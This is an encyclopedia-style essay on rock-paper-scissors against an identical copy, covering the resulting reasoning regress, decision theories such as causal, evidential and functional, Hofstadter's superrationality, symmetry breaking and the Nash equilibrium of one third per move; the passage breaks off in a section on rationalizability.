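# Rock-paper-scissors against a copy of oneself, and the regress it creates

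## The game, the copy and the loop

Rock-paper-scissors is a hand game in which two players simultaneously show one of three moves. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock; if both players show the same move, they tie. The game becomes a puzzle for decision theory (the study of what a single agent has reason to choose) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) when the opponent is an identical copy of the player. Suppose an agent settles on rock. Its opponent thinks exactly as it does, so the agent can infer that the opponent has settled on rock too. Paper would beat rock, but the opponent can make the same inference and has the same reason to switch to paper. The same reasoning then gives both of them a reason to switch from paper to scissors, from scissors back to rock, and so on without end.

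### Moves and payoffs

A win usually scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table shows the agent's payoffs. The copy's payoff is always the same number with the sign reversed, so the two add up to zero, which makes the game zero-sum.

| | Copy plays rock | Copy plays paper | Copy plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Agent plays paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent plays scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

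A best response is the move, or mix of moves, with the highest expected score given a belief about what the opponent will play. If an agent is sure its opponent will play rock, its best response is paper, which scores +1. If it is unsure, it has to average each move's score over the opponent's possible moves. Suppose it expects rock with probability 1/2, and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. Rock then scores 0 on average, because the wins against scissors cancel the losses to paper. Paper scores 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4 and scissors scores 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, so paper is again the best response.

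A pure strategy is to play one definite move. A mixed strategy is to choose a move at random with stated probabilities, which requires a source of random bits, such as coin tosses. Without such a source, a decision procedure is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same move.

Rock-paper-scissors has no solution in pure strategies. *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors* (Sakai, 2022) goes through the test that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) for finding games that have one. Each player finds the worst result of each move and picks the move whose worst result is least bad. If the two choices guarantee the same value, the game is "strictly determined". In rock-paper-scissors every move has the same worst result, −1, so the test gives no reason to prefer one. None of the nine cells of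 the table is stable either. After a win and a loss, the loser would rather have played a different move, and after a tie both players would.

### What counts as a copy

People who state the puzzle tend to say "identical copy" and leave it there, but the phrase covers opponents that behave quite differently.

An exact copy has the same decision procedure, the same inputs and the same random bits, so it must make the same move. The two players can therefore only tie, and each gets 0. Tossing a coin does not help, because the copy's coin falls the same way. Even a small difference in inputs can allow different moves. If a referee tells one program that it is player one and the other that it is player two, a program that uses the label can make a different move in each role.

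A same-program copy has the same decision procedure but its own independent random bits. If the procedure is deterministic, the two players still make the same move, because the procedure doesn't use the bits. If the procedure randomizes, they can make different moves. For example, if both play rock with probability 1/2 and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each, they tie with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, and each wins with probability 5/16. The agent can infer such an opponent's probabilities, but not which move it will make.

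Suppose instead that the opponent only reasons similarly to the agent, and plays the same move as the agent 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time. An agent that has chosen rock now expects rock with probability 0.6, so paper appears to be worth 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. The agent gains that 0.4 if the opponent's move stays the same when the agent switches. But if the opponent's move shifts along with the agent's, 60 per cent of rounds are still ties, the wins and losses cancel out, and switching gains nothing.

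How far an agent should treat another's move as tied to its own is unsettled. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine two robots with the same source code and experiences, and ask whether one should act as though its decisions controlled both. They mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over an exact copy, and that this control falls off sharply as the resemblance weakens. They ask how that would work but give no formula for it.

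### The loop, step by step

For an exact copy, and for a same-program copy whose procedure is deterministic, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The agent leans towards rock.
2. The copy runs the same procedure, so the copy leans towards rock.
3. The best response to rock is paper, so the agent changes to paper.
4. The copy has made the same change, so it now leans towards paper.
5. The best response to paper is scissors, so the agent changes to scissors.
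6. The copy has changed to scissors too.
7. The best response to scissors is rock. The agent is back where it began, and step 2 applies again.

The agent's reasoning alternates between two steps. In mirroring, it predicts that the copy will make the same move it does. In replying, it switches to the move that beats the predicted one. If the moves are numbered rock = 0, paper = 1 and scissors = 2, counting in a circle so that 2 + 1 returns to 0, each move loses to the next number up. Mirroring takes the agent's move *m* to the prediction *m*, and replying takes that prediction to the new move *m* + 1. The agent needs a fixed point, an input that a rule returns unchanged. Here, that would be a prediction that stays true once both players act on it. This would require *m* = *m* + 1, which none of the three numbers satisfies.

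Neither operation causes a regress by itself. Against an opponent that always shows rock, the agent plays paper and has no reason to switch. If the rules paid both players for showing the same move, an agent leaning towards rock would infer that its copy was too, and would have every reason to stay with rock. The regress requires both a copy and payoffs that reward each player for choosing the move that beats the other's.

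The regress is a series of reasoning steps, each starting from the result of the one before. It has no last step, because the agent can always reason further from whatever it concludes. Although the steps never end, they yield only three answers, which repeat in a fixed order, so an agent that began with rock is back at rock after 3 steps, or 300. The answers do not converge in the way that a series of ever finer estimates might. An agent that noticed the cycle could stop working through it, since it would already know what every later step yields, but it would still not know which of the three moves to make.

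### Who wins when the players stop at different depths

A player's level of reasoning is the number of times it has replaced its move with the one that beats it. A player at level 0 plays its starting move. Suppose both players start from rock and the opponent stops at level 0.

| Agent stops at level | Agent's move | Result against rock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rock | tie |
| 1 | paper | win |
| 2 | scissors | loss |
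| 3 | rock | tie |
| 4 | paper | win |

The same pattern holds if the opponent stops at a level other than 0. If it stops at level 5, an agent at level 6 wins, an agent at level 7 loses and an agent at level 8 ties. The result depends only on the remainder when the gap between the players' levels is divided by three. Thinking further therefore doesn't always help, since a player two levels beyond its opponent loses and would have done better to stop sooner. All of this assumes that both players start from the same move. If the opponent starts from paper and the agent from rock, the results shift by one place.

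Identical players have the same starting move and the same rule for stopping, so they stop at the same level and tie. A player can win by going exactly one level deeper than the opponent, but neither copy can do this because whatever one does, the other does too.

### A schoolboy and a train to Dover

Writers described this kind of reasoning long before game theory. In Poe's *The Purloined Letter* (1978 edition), first printed in 1844, the detective Dupin describes a boy of eight who won all the marbles in his school at "even and odd". One player hides some marbles in his fist, and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd, winning a marble if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. Against a simpleton who holds an even number, the boy guesses odd and loses. He judges that the simpleton has just enough cunning to switch to odd for the second round, so he guesses odd again and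 wins. Against a simpleton "a degree above the first", he reasons one level further. He expects this opponent to think of switching, decide that it is too obvious, and stay with even, so he guesses even and wins.

The two opponents are one level apart and call for opposite guesses, so the boy has to judge how deeply his opponent reasons rather than simply out-think him. He tells Dupin that he copies the opponent's facial expression as closely as he can and waits to see what thoughts come. Dupin complains that the Prefect of the Paris police, who cannot find the stolen letter, errs "by being too deep or too shallow", which is also the lesson of the table above. The method would not help the boy against a second boy who used it, because each would be studying the other's face for a thought the other had not yet had.

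Sakai identifies Poe's game as what game theorists call matching pennies, and takes the boy's winnings as an objection to von Neumann and Morgenstern, in whose theory neither side has an advantage if both choose even or odd with a 50-50 chance. The objection seems weaker than Sakai suggests, because the boy could not have predicted a player who really chose at random, and the boys he beat were plainly not choosing that way.

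Morgenstern came to the problem through Sherlock Holmes. Sakai dates his first use of the example to 1928, and *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Uneasy Money, 2017), by the economist David Glasner, includes a fuller version from Morgenstern's 1935 article on perfect foresight. Holmes takes the train from London to Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster special train and wait at Dover, so he gets off at a station on the way. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen that and gone to the same station, in which case Holmes should have stayed on to Dover, and Moriarty should have gone to Dover after all. Morgenstern thought that this chain could "never be broken by an act of knowledge", only by an arbitrary decision, which the other party would also have to foresee.

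Economic theorists of his day assumed that everyone in a market foresees the future perfectly. He objected that this would require people to be "exactly equal demi-gods", which is close to a population of copies. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible.

In their 1944 book, Morgenstern and von Neumann assigned payoffs to the chase. In Sakai's version, Moriarty scores 2 if he catches Holmes at either station, 0 if Holmes gets off early while Moriarty goes on to Dover, and −1 if Holmes escapes from Dover. No pair of definite plans is stable, but a pair of mixed strategies is. Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5 and Holmes with probability 2/5, which gives Moriarty an average score of 4/5. Moriarty wants them to end up at the same station and Holmes doesn't, so they are never in the same position, however alike their minds. The same is true of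 Poe's holder and guesser. In rock-paper-scissors, both players have the same moves and the same aim, so a player can face an opponent identical in every respect.

Glasner also explains what went wrong in Morgenstern's argument, drawing on Friedrich Hayek's 1937 paper "Economics and Knowledge". Morgenstern treated correct foresight as something people need before they can reach an equilibrium. Hayek treated it as part of the definition of equilibrium, since everyone's expectations are right when everyone's plans fit together. On Uneasy Money, Glasner applies this to Holmes and Moriarty. If they play once and cannot use mixed strategies, there is no equilibrium, and therefore no correct foresight for either of them to have. The same holds for the agent and its copy as long as they don't randomize their moves, so more intelligence would not help them.

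### A prediction that makes itself false

Demski and Garrabrant express the same difficulty in logic with the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it is not true; if it is not true, then what it says is correct, so it is true. They compare it to drawing a map of a road that a construction team is still building, when the team will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. No map can be correct, because the team will always build a different road from the one on the map.

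A prediction about one's copy is a map of this sort. The agent predicts rock, which would be right if it didn't act on the prediction, but it plays paper to beat rock. The copy has made the same prediction about the agent, so it also plays paper, and the prediction of rock is false. The players' predictions cycle through three values, rather than two as in the liar sentence, but both problems come from a claim that affects its own truth. A logician can leave the liar sentence without a truth value, but the players must each show a hand on the count of three.

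Demski and Garrabrant say the paradox can arise if the players are trying to win and can predict each other better than chance. If they aren't trying to win, the problem goes away, since a player who shows rock out of habit will do so whatever it foresees, and correct predictions of its move stay correct. Their predictions need to be only slightly better than chance, which is being right a third of the time. Suppose each player is right 40 per cent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other two moves, and always plays the move that beats its prediction. Then it wins 40 per cent of rounds, ties 30 and loses 30, for an average of +0.1. Both players would average +0.1, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. An exact copy is the extreme case, where an agent that has settled on its own move can predict the other's with certainty.

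Game theory removes the contradiction by having each player choose each move with probability one third, so neither can predict the other better than chance. This describes where the players end up, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that trying to get there by working out what the other will do can still fail. If each player runs a model of the other's computation, neither run ever finishes. They also observe that if an agent resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells it, the predictor must either be inaccurate or withhold its prediction. An agent facing its copy makes the prediction itself, so the prediction can't be withheld from it.

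## The argument from symmetry: what follows from knowing the other player is identical

An exact copy makes whatever move the agent makes, so the game can only end in a tie, which scores 0. Rock, paper and scissors therefore all score 0. An agent that notices this at the start doesn't need to reason through the regress, because no move can do better than any other.

The agent still has to choose among equally good moves, so it needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first move in alphabetical order. That rule picks paper, and because the copy uses the same rule, the two tie. Exact copies always make the same move, so they can reach only the three diagonal cells of the payoff table, where the moves match. The agent may restart the loop by noticing that scissors would have beaten paper, but that would require it to show scissors while the copy still showed paper, which is impossible for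 exact copies.

The argument requires the agent to be sure that its opponent is a copy. Always playing paper ties against a copy but loses to an opponent who knows the rule and plays scissors. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of facing its copy and a 10 per cent chance of facing this exploiter. Paper then scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 on average. Picking each move with probability one third, using random bits that the exploiter can't see, averages 0 against either opponent. An agent with any such doubt therefore has a reason to randomize, but only because it might face the exploiter.

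### What would have happened if the agent had switched

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent may reason about the cells off the diagonal, where the two players choose differently. They usually discuss this using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version in which an agent plays against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, know that they reason alike, and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

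A follower of causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. Her choice doesn't affect her twin's, so she treats the twin's choice as settled and sees that defecting adds $1,000 either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000. A follower of evidential decision theory chooses the act she would be most pleased to learn she had done. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would know that her twin had too, so she cooperates.

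Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both, leads to cooperation for a different reason. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that her twin also computes, and asks which output would have the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, even though they don't affect each other.

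The evidential and functional theories disagree about correlations that don't come from a shared computation. In one standard example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion isn't computing her decision. The theories agree when the opponent is an exact copy, but they could differ for the merely similar opponent of the previous section, who matches the agent's move 60 per cent of the time. An evidential reasoner expects a 60 per cent match whichever move it makes, so it is indifferent among the three moves. A functional reasoner would first have to know whether the resemblance comes from shared reasoning or from, say, a habit that both players learned at the same school.

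| Theory | The copy's move, when the agent considers switching | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Rock-paper-scissors against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | stays as it is | defect | play whatever beats the expected move |
| Evidential | switches too, since the agent's move is evidence about it | cooperate | all three moves are worth 0 |
| Functional | switches too, since one function produces both moves | cooperate | all three moves are worth 0 |

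Only the causal reasoner has trouble with rock-paper-scissors. If it starts out thinking the copy is equally likely to make each move, every move has an expected score of 0 and it may pick any of them. But once it has picked rock, it has learned that the copy picked rock too, and paper now seems to be worth +1. Philosophers call such a choice unratifiable, meaning that it no longer looks best when the agent supposes it has finally decided on it.

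Many philosophers still take the causal side. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory's advice in the twin case insane, because defecting is better whatever the twin does. He thinks an agent who would have done better by being irrational was still right to be rational. He also objects, more technically, that a functional reasoner has to suppose that a function gives a different output from the one it actually gives, which is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to reason from one without reaching absurd conclusions. Schwarz suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possibly true.

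That repair would work just as well for the symmetry argument. An agent can suppose that it is the kind that plays rock, infer that its copy is the same kind, and calculate a payoff of 0, then do the same for paper and scissors. Schwarz also points out that a causal reasoner will cooperate with her twin if she cares about the twin's fate as much as her own. Because rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, an agent that gave both scores equal weight would be indifferent among all nine outcomes, and the loop would never start.

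Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case for functional decision theory on winnings, because functional reasoners leave the twin dilemma with a thousand times as much money as causal reasoners. Neither theory has such an advantage in rock-paper-scissors between exact copies. Two causal reasoners tie if they manage to choose at all, just as two functional reasoners do. The symmetry argument instead gives the players a way to stop deliberating.

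### Superrationality

The best-known version of the argument predates functional decision theory. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter describes writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid each player $3, mutual defection paid each $1, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would earn $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D.

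Hofstadter thought the answer was plainly C. If reasoning alone determines a choice, every good reasoner will make the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. The players will therefore all send the same letter, so they need only ask which letter is better when everyone sends it. He called people who reason this way superrational, and defined the term recursively by saying that superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. He presented this as a way to take in all the reasoning about reasoning "in a finite swoop" instead of level by level.

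Hofstadter's friends mostly disagreed. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner defected with regret after complaining of "endless regresses" in which the others would anticipate his response to each guess he made about them. Those results don't refute the argument, which concerns players who know that they reason alike. Hofstadter's friends knew only what his letter told them, that they were all very bright, and he thought several of the six cooperators had chosen to cooperate for the wrong reasons.

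Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post about problems he could not solve, examined the regress more closely. An agent shouldn't cooperate merely because it predicts that the other will, since it does better by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. It should cooperate only if the other agent will match its choice. But the other agent applies the same condition, so each one's policy depends on how the other's policy depends on its own, and so on. Yudkowsky argued that symmetry stops this regress in the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents face the same problem and reason in the same way, so their actions will match, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. He had no general method for problems that lack this symmetry and involve many agents with different options.

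A reply in the discussion under the post explains why the shortcut is legitimate. Someone who can prove that two computations have the same structure can conclude that they have the same output, even if both contain unresolved regresses. A rock-paper-scissors player can therefore know that its copy's move will equal its own before knowing what either move is. The proof assumes that there is an output. If both copies reason forever, they still behave identically, but neither makes a move.

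### Why symmetry settles one game and not the other

In the prisoner's dilemma, symmetry leaves two possible outcomes, and one is better. In rock-paper-scissors it leaves three, rock against rock, paper against paper and scissors against scissors, all worth 0. Hofstadter's argument depends on asking which move is better if everyone makes it, and in rock-paper-scissors no move is better than the others.

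Certain cooperation is still best when the players can randomize. Hofstadter considered players who cooperate with the same probability *p* but randomize independently. Each can then expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars from a game against one opponent, which rises steadily from $1 at *p* = 0 to $3 at *p* = 1. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) generalizes this reasoning as co-action, in which each agent maximizes its expected payoff on the assumption that the others in its position use the same probabilities.

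The rule suits language models, which normally pick their words partly at random. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a report on training a language model by rewarding its choices, describes two instances of a model with the same weights and prompt. They have effectively the same probability of cooperating but choose independently, which makes them same-program copies. In the report's game, each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone cooperator scores −1 and a lone defector scores 2. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each has an expected score of *p*² − *p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p*. Raising *p* therefore always raises the expected score of both, even though one instance will sometimes cooperate while the other defects.

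Suppose two copies of the same program play rock-paper-scissors, each showing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The agent wins with probability *rs* + *pr* + *sp*, and it loses with the same probability because the copy can beat it in the same ways that it can beat the copy. Its average payoff is therefore 0 for any *r*, *p* and *s*. Symmetry gives the agent no more reason to mix evenly than to play rock every time, and the case for playing each move one third of the time has to come from equilibrium theory.

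Hofstadter tells a story that is closer to rock-paper-scissors than his own dilemma is. Two friends with the same taste in music learn of two concerts on the same evening. One of them prefers concert A but would love a report on concert B from Jane, whose judgment she trusts as her own. But Jane will go to A as well, for the same reason. The more alike they are, the more useful Jane's report would be, and the less likely Jane is to provide it. Hofstadter meant the story to show that defecting undermines one's reasons for defecting. Cooperating doesn't undermine its own reasons, so his players can settle on it. In rock-paper-scissors every move undermines the reason for making it, because a player chooses it expecting the other to show something else, and an identical player will show the same thing.

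### Winning at matching and losing at mismatching

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, clearly shows how much depends on the payoffs. Two exact copies each choose heads or tails. In the first game, each gets a point only if their choices match. Since the agent knows its copy will do whatever it does, it picks heads, which comes first in the alphabet, and wins. In the second game, each gets a point only if their choices differ. If the copies have independent random bits, they can choose at random and succeed half the time, but if their random bits are the same, their choices always match and they fail.

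A game theorist would normally call the matching and mismatching games the same game, because swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns one into the other. Yet the copies are certain to win the matching game and, with shared bits, certain to lose the mismatching game. The post's author accepts the reasoning in both cases, concludes that something is wrong with expecting rational play not to depend on the options' names, and calls this failure "unfixable in principle".

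Rock-paper-scissors allows the same trick. Suppose that, for the second player only, "rock" means showing paper, "paper" means showing scissors and "scissors" means showing rock. If two copies choose the same word, the second player now always wins. Only one player's vocabulary has changed, but the game is no longer symmetric as *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) defines the term when it extends Hofstadter's reasoning to other games. That definition requires that the players have identical options and that exchanging the players leaves the payoffs unchanged. If neither copy knows which player it is, each still has an expected payoff of 0, but one of them will win.

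Even the easy game, in which the players try to match, depends on the options having names. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) considers a coordination game in which several colours have the same payoff, and points out that players cannot single one out without some prior coordination device. Exact copies have such a device, because any arbitrary preference will do as long as both have it. In the mismatching game, sharing every preference is a problem because it leads both players towards the same option.

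One person who replied to the post saw no real puzzle in it. They argued that, without randomness, a superrational player sees two actions that both score in the first game and two that both fail in the second. In their view, the games look equivalent only to someone who imagines saying heads while the copy says tails, which can't happen. The author answered that describing a game doesn't require imagining this, only a rule for what each pair of choices would score. The author seems to be right about this, since the payoff table for rock-paper-scissors also has six cells that exact copies will never reach, and the game can't be described without them.

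### Ways of telling the copies apart

Other respondents looked for a way to win the mismatching game. The simplest is to number the players and let each see its own number, so that player 1 can choose heads and player 2 tails. The author answered that this gives up what made copies interesting, because twins who can see different numbers need not choose alike in the prisoner's dilemma either.

The numbers also don't help an agent that reasons only about its own next move. Suppose copy 1 considers what choosing heads would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses heads, then by symmetry choosing tails implies that copy 2 chooses tails, and the copies fail either way. If choosing heads implies that copy 2 chooses tails, then choosing tails implies that copy 2 chooses heads, so both options look equally good and copy 1 may as well choose heads. Copy 2 reasons the same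 way and also chooses heads.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a repair by Wei Dai. Before it looks at its number, the agent considers every possible rule *f* for turning inputs into moves and computes the expected utility of each:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *E*, U(*E*) is the value of an outcome, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the rule with the highest total, and only then looks at its number and follows the rule. With two numbers and two options there are four rules, and the two that succeed are "heads if 1, tails if 2" and the reverse. These are equally good, but both copies break the tie in the same way and so follow the same rule. McAllister notes that Dai does not specify how the agent arrives at the probabilities M, which is where an agent's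 knowledge about its copies would have to enter.

The person who suggested numbering the players also proposed using signals from the environment. A traffic light, for example, keeps two drivers at a crossing from both stopping or both going. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by ignoring the signal. The light works because it shows red to one road and green to the other. A signal that looks the same to both copies doesn't help them act differently. If each responds by independently choosing heads with probability *q*, they mismatch with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one half. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) works with copies whose coins have the same odds but can land differently. It notes that making the copies act differently according to who is who requires something to have already broken the symmetry between them.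 It does not treat this requirement as a flaw, since real players often know who is who.

The longest exchange was with someone who works on distributed computing, the study of how separate processes coordinate. Researchers in that field commonly assume that every process runs the same algorithm, and they treat agreement (getting the processes to settle on one value) and symmetry-breaking (getting them to settle on different ones) as separate problems. On this view, it is unsurprising that copies can reach agreement but not break symmetry. If the copies can communicate and have independent random bits, they can also break symmetry, using a standard method of electing a leader. Each tosses a coin *n* times, reads the results as a binary number and sends it to the other. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller one says 0 and the other says 1. If they are equal, each tosses once more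 and uses that result to choose its number. The numbers are equal with probability 1/2ⁿ, so with ten tosses the chance of failure is less than one in a thousand.

The author replied that a channel is useless to a perfect copy, which can predict the message it will receive by asking itself what it would send. This is true of exact copies, who would send each other the same number however many coins they tossed. The opposing view, that messages help, is right about copies that share only a program, because their random bits can differ.

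### A price on ties

In the ordinary game none of this affects the score, because identical players get 0 on average however they play. If each player instead scores −1 for a tie, and still scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the players share an interest in making different moves.

| Players | Average score for each |
|---|---|
| Exact copies | −1 |
| Same-program copies, each mixing evenly with its own bits | −1/3 |
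| Copies with visible numbers and an agreed rule | 0 |

Exact copies always tie, so each always scores −1. For same-program copies that show rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, wins and losses cancel, so the average score is minus the chance of a tie, −(*r*² + *p*² + *s*²). This average is highest, at −1/3, when the three probabilities are equal. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give −3/8, and a deterministic program gives −1. So when ties are penalized, the symmetry argument leads to a probability of 1/3 for each move, which it cannot do in the ordinary game.

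Giving the players visible numbers works even better. Under the rule "player 1 shows rock, player 2 shows paper", they never tie, because player 2 always wins, scoring +1 to player 1's −1. Each player averages 0 if it is equally likely to be given either number.

Under this rule player 1 always loses, a weakness the penny game lacks. Once player 1 sees its number, it would rather show scissors, which beats paper. Player 2 can foresee this and switch to rock, so player 1 would do better with paper, and the loop returns, now repeating every six steps instead of three. The rule works only if an agent that chose it before seeing its number will stick to it afterwards.

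Hofstadter met the same difficulty in a puzzle he called the Platonia dilemma. One of twenty people can win a billion dollars by sending a telegram, but nobody wins if more than one person sends one. Superrational players should each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular face comes up, which gives each player a little under a 2 per cent chance of the prize. Players who roll any of the other nineteen faces will be tempted to send one anyway. Hofstadter replied that someone who ignores the die never really decided to go by it. His solution also needs the dice to be independent, because twenty exact copies would all roll the same face, and either all of them or none would send a telegram.

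### Playing until someone wins

People usually settle a tie at rock-paper-scissors by playing again, but exact copies would keep tying forever. After each tie they have the same bits and the same record of past rounds, so remembering those rounds can't lead them to make different moves. The same is true of same-program copies if their program is deterministic.

If the copies mix evenly with independent bits, each round has a 2/3 chance of producing a winner, so the game takes 1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5 rounds on average. The chance that they are still tied after five rounds is 1 in 243. A somewhat uneven mix works nearly as well. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a round produces a winner 5/8 of the time, and the average rises only to 1.6 rounds.

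## Equilibrium theory: why one third each is the only stable answer

The symmetry argument gives exact copies a reason to stop deliberating, but no basis for choosing a strategy, because every strategy has a value of 0. Equilibrium theory has a stricter test. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could score more by changing only its own strategy. Because copies run the same program, they use the same strategy, so they are in equilibrium exactly when that strategy is a best response to itself.

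### Deriving the mix

No pure strategy is stable, because another move always beats it, so only mixed strategies remain. Suppose the copy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Each of the agent's moves beats one of the copy's possible moves and loses to another.

| Agent's move | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | *s* | *p* | *s* − *p* |
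| Paper | *r* | *s* | *r* − *s* |
| Scissors | *p* | *r* | *p* − *r* |

The three average scores always add up to 0, so either all of them are 0 or at least one is positive. An agent that uses the same mix as its copy averages 0. If any move scored more than 0, the agent would do better to make that move every time, and the mix would not be a best response to itself. All three scores must therefore be 0, so *s* = *p*, *r* = *s* and *p* = *r*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, each is one third.

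Allowing the players to use different mixes adds no further equilibria. Either player can guarantee an average of 0 by mixing evenly, so at equilibrium neither averages less than 0, and because the game is zero-sum, neither averages more. None of the agent's moves can then score above 0 against its opponent's mix, so the opponent's probabilities must satisfy *s* ≤ *p* ≤ *r* ≤ *s*, which is possible only if all three are equal. The same argument applies to the agent's own mix. The cycle in which each move beats another therefore forces the probabilities to be equal, and it also keeps the regress going.

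The even mix is stable only in the sense that a player gains nothing by leaving it. Players who are slightly off it don't drift back. If the copy plays rock with probability 0.34 and paper and scissors with probability 0.33 each, then on average paper scores +0.01, rock 0 and scissors −0.01. The agent's best response is to play paper every time, which restarts the loop.

### What a fixed point adds

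In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if the players can randomize among their moves, and that at least one equilibrium is symmetric. Nash defined a symmetry as a way of exchanging the players or renaming their moves that leaves the payoffs unchanged. A symmetric equilibrium is one that no symmetry of the game alters. So if the players are in identical positions, there is always an equilibrium in which they use the same strategy.

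The second theorem gives the answer for rock-paper-scissors without algebra. If both players rename rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, the payoff table stays the same. A symmetric equilibrium must also stay the same under this renaming, so each move must have probability one third.

Nash's symmetry condition can be stricter than copies need. In the matching game of the previous section, swapping "heads" and "tails" leaves the game unchanged, so Nash's symmetric equilibrium must make both words equally likely. Each copy therefore tosses a fair coin, and they match only half the time. The alphabetical rule always succeeds and is also an equilibrium, but Nash's condition excludes it because it depends on the words.

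Nash's proof also shows how looking for a fixed point differs from reasoning step by step. His rule for adjusting a mix raises each move's weight by the amount, if any, by which that move would outscore the mix's average, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. At least one move in the mix does no better than the average, so the rule adds nothing to its weight, and its share would shrink if any other move gained weight. If the rule leaves a mix unchanged, then no move beats the mix's average, so the mix is an equilibrium.

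A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer implies that such a mix must exist. The possible mixes of three moves form a triangle with a pure strategy at each corner. By this theorem, any rule that moves points within a triangle without sudden jumps leaves at least one point where it was. The best response does jump, for example from all rock to all paper, so Nash needed a smoother rule.

Two copies that applied his rule repeatedly would not reach the answer. The table shows what happens if both start with rock and adjust together.

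| Adjustments made | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 |
| 8 | 11/21 | 3/21 | 7/21 |

The mix favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, circling the centre of the triangle much as the original loop cycles through the three moves. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, whether or not any sequence of steps reaches it. An agent that knows this can stop iterating and solve for the fixed point directly.

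The loop's rule replaces each move with the one that beats it, so no single move is a fixed point. Applied to a mix, the rule turns the probabilities (*r*, *p*, *s*) into (*s*, *r*, *p*), which rotates the triangle of possible mixes by a third of a turn. Only the centre, where each move has probability one third, stays fixed. An agent that draws a move from this even mix and then reasons one level further still plays each move a third of the time.

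### Why rationality alone selects nothing

Knowing the fixed point does not by itself give an agent a reason to play it. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, agreed that only a Nash equilibrium will still occur if the players foresee it, but denied that rationality requires them to play it. Because players choose without seeing each other's moves, he thought rationality could require only that each player's choice rest on consistent beliefs. Pearce (1984) independently developed the same idea in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, published in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

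To be what they called rationalizable, a move had to be a best response to some belief about the opponent. Every opponent move that the belief treats as possible must in turn be a best response to some belief the opponent could hold about the player, and so on without end.

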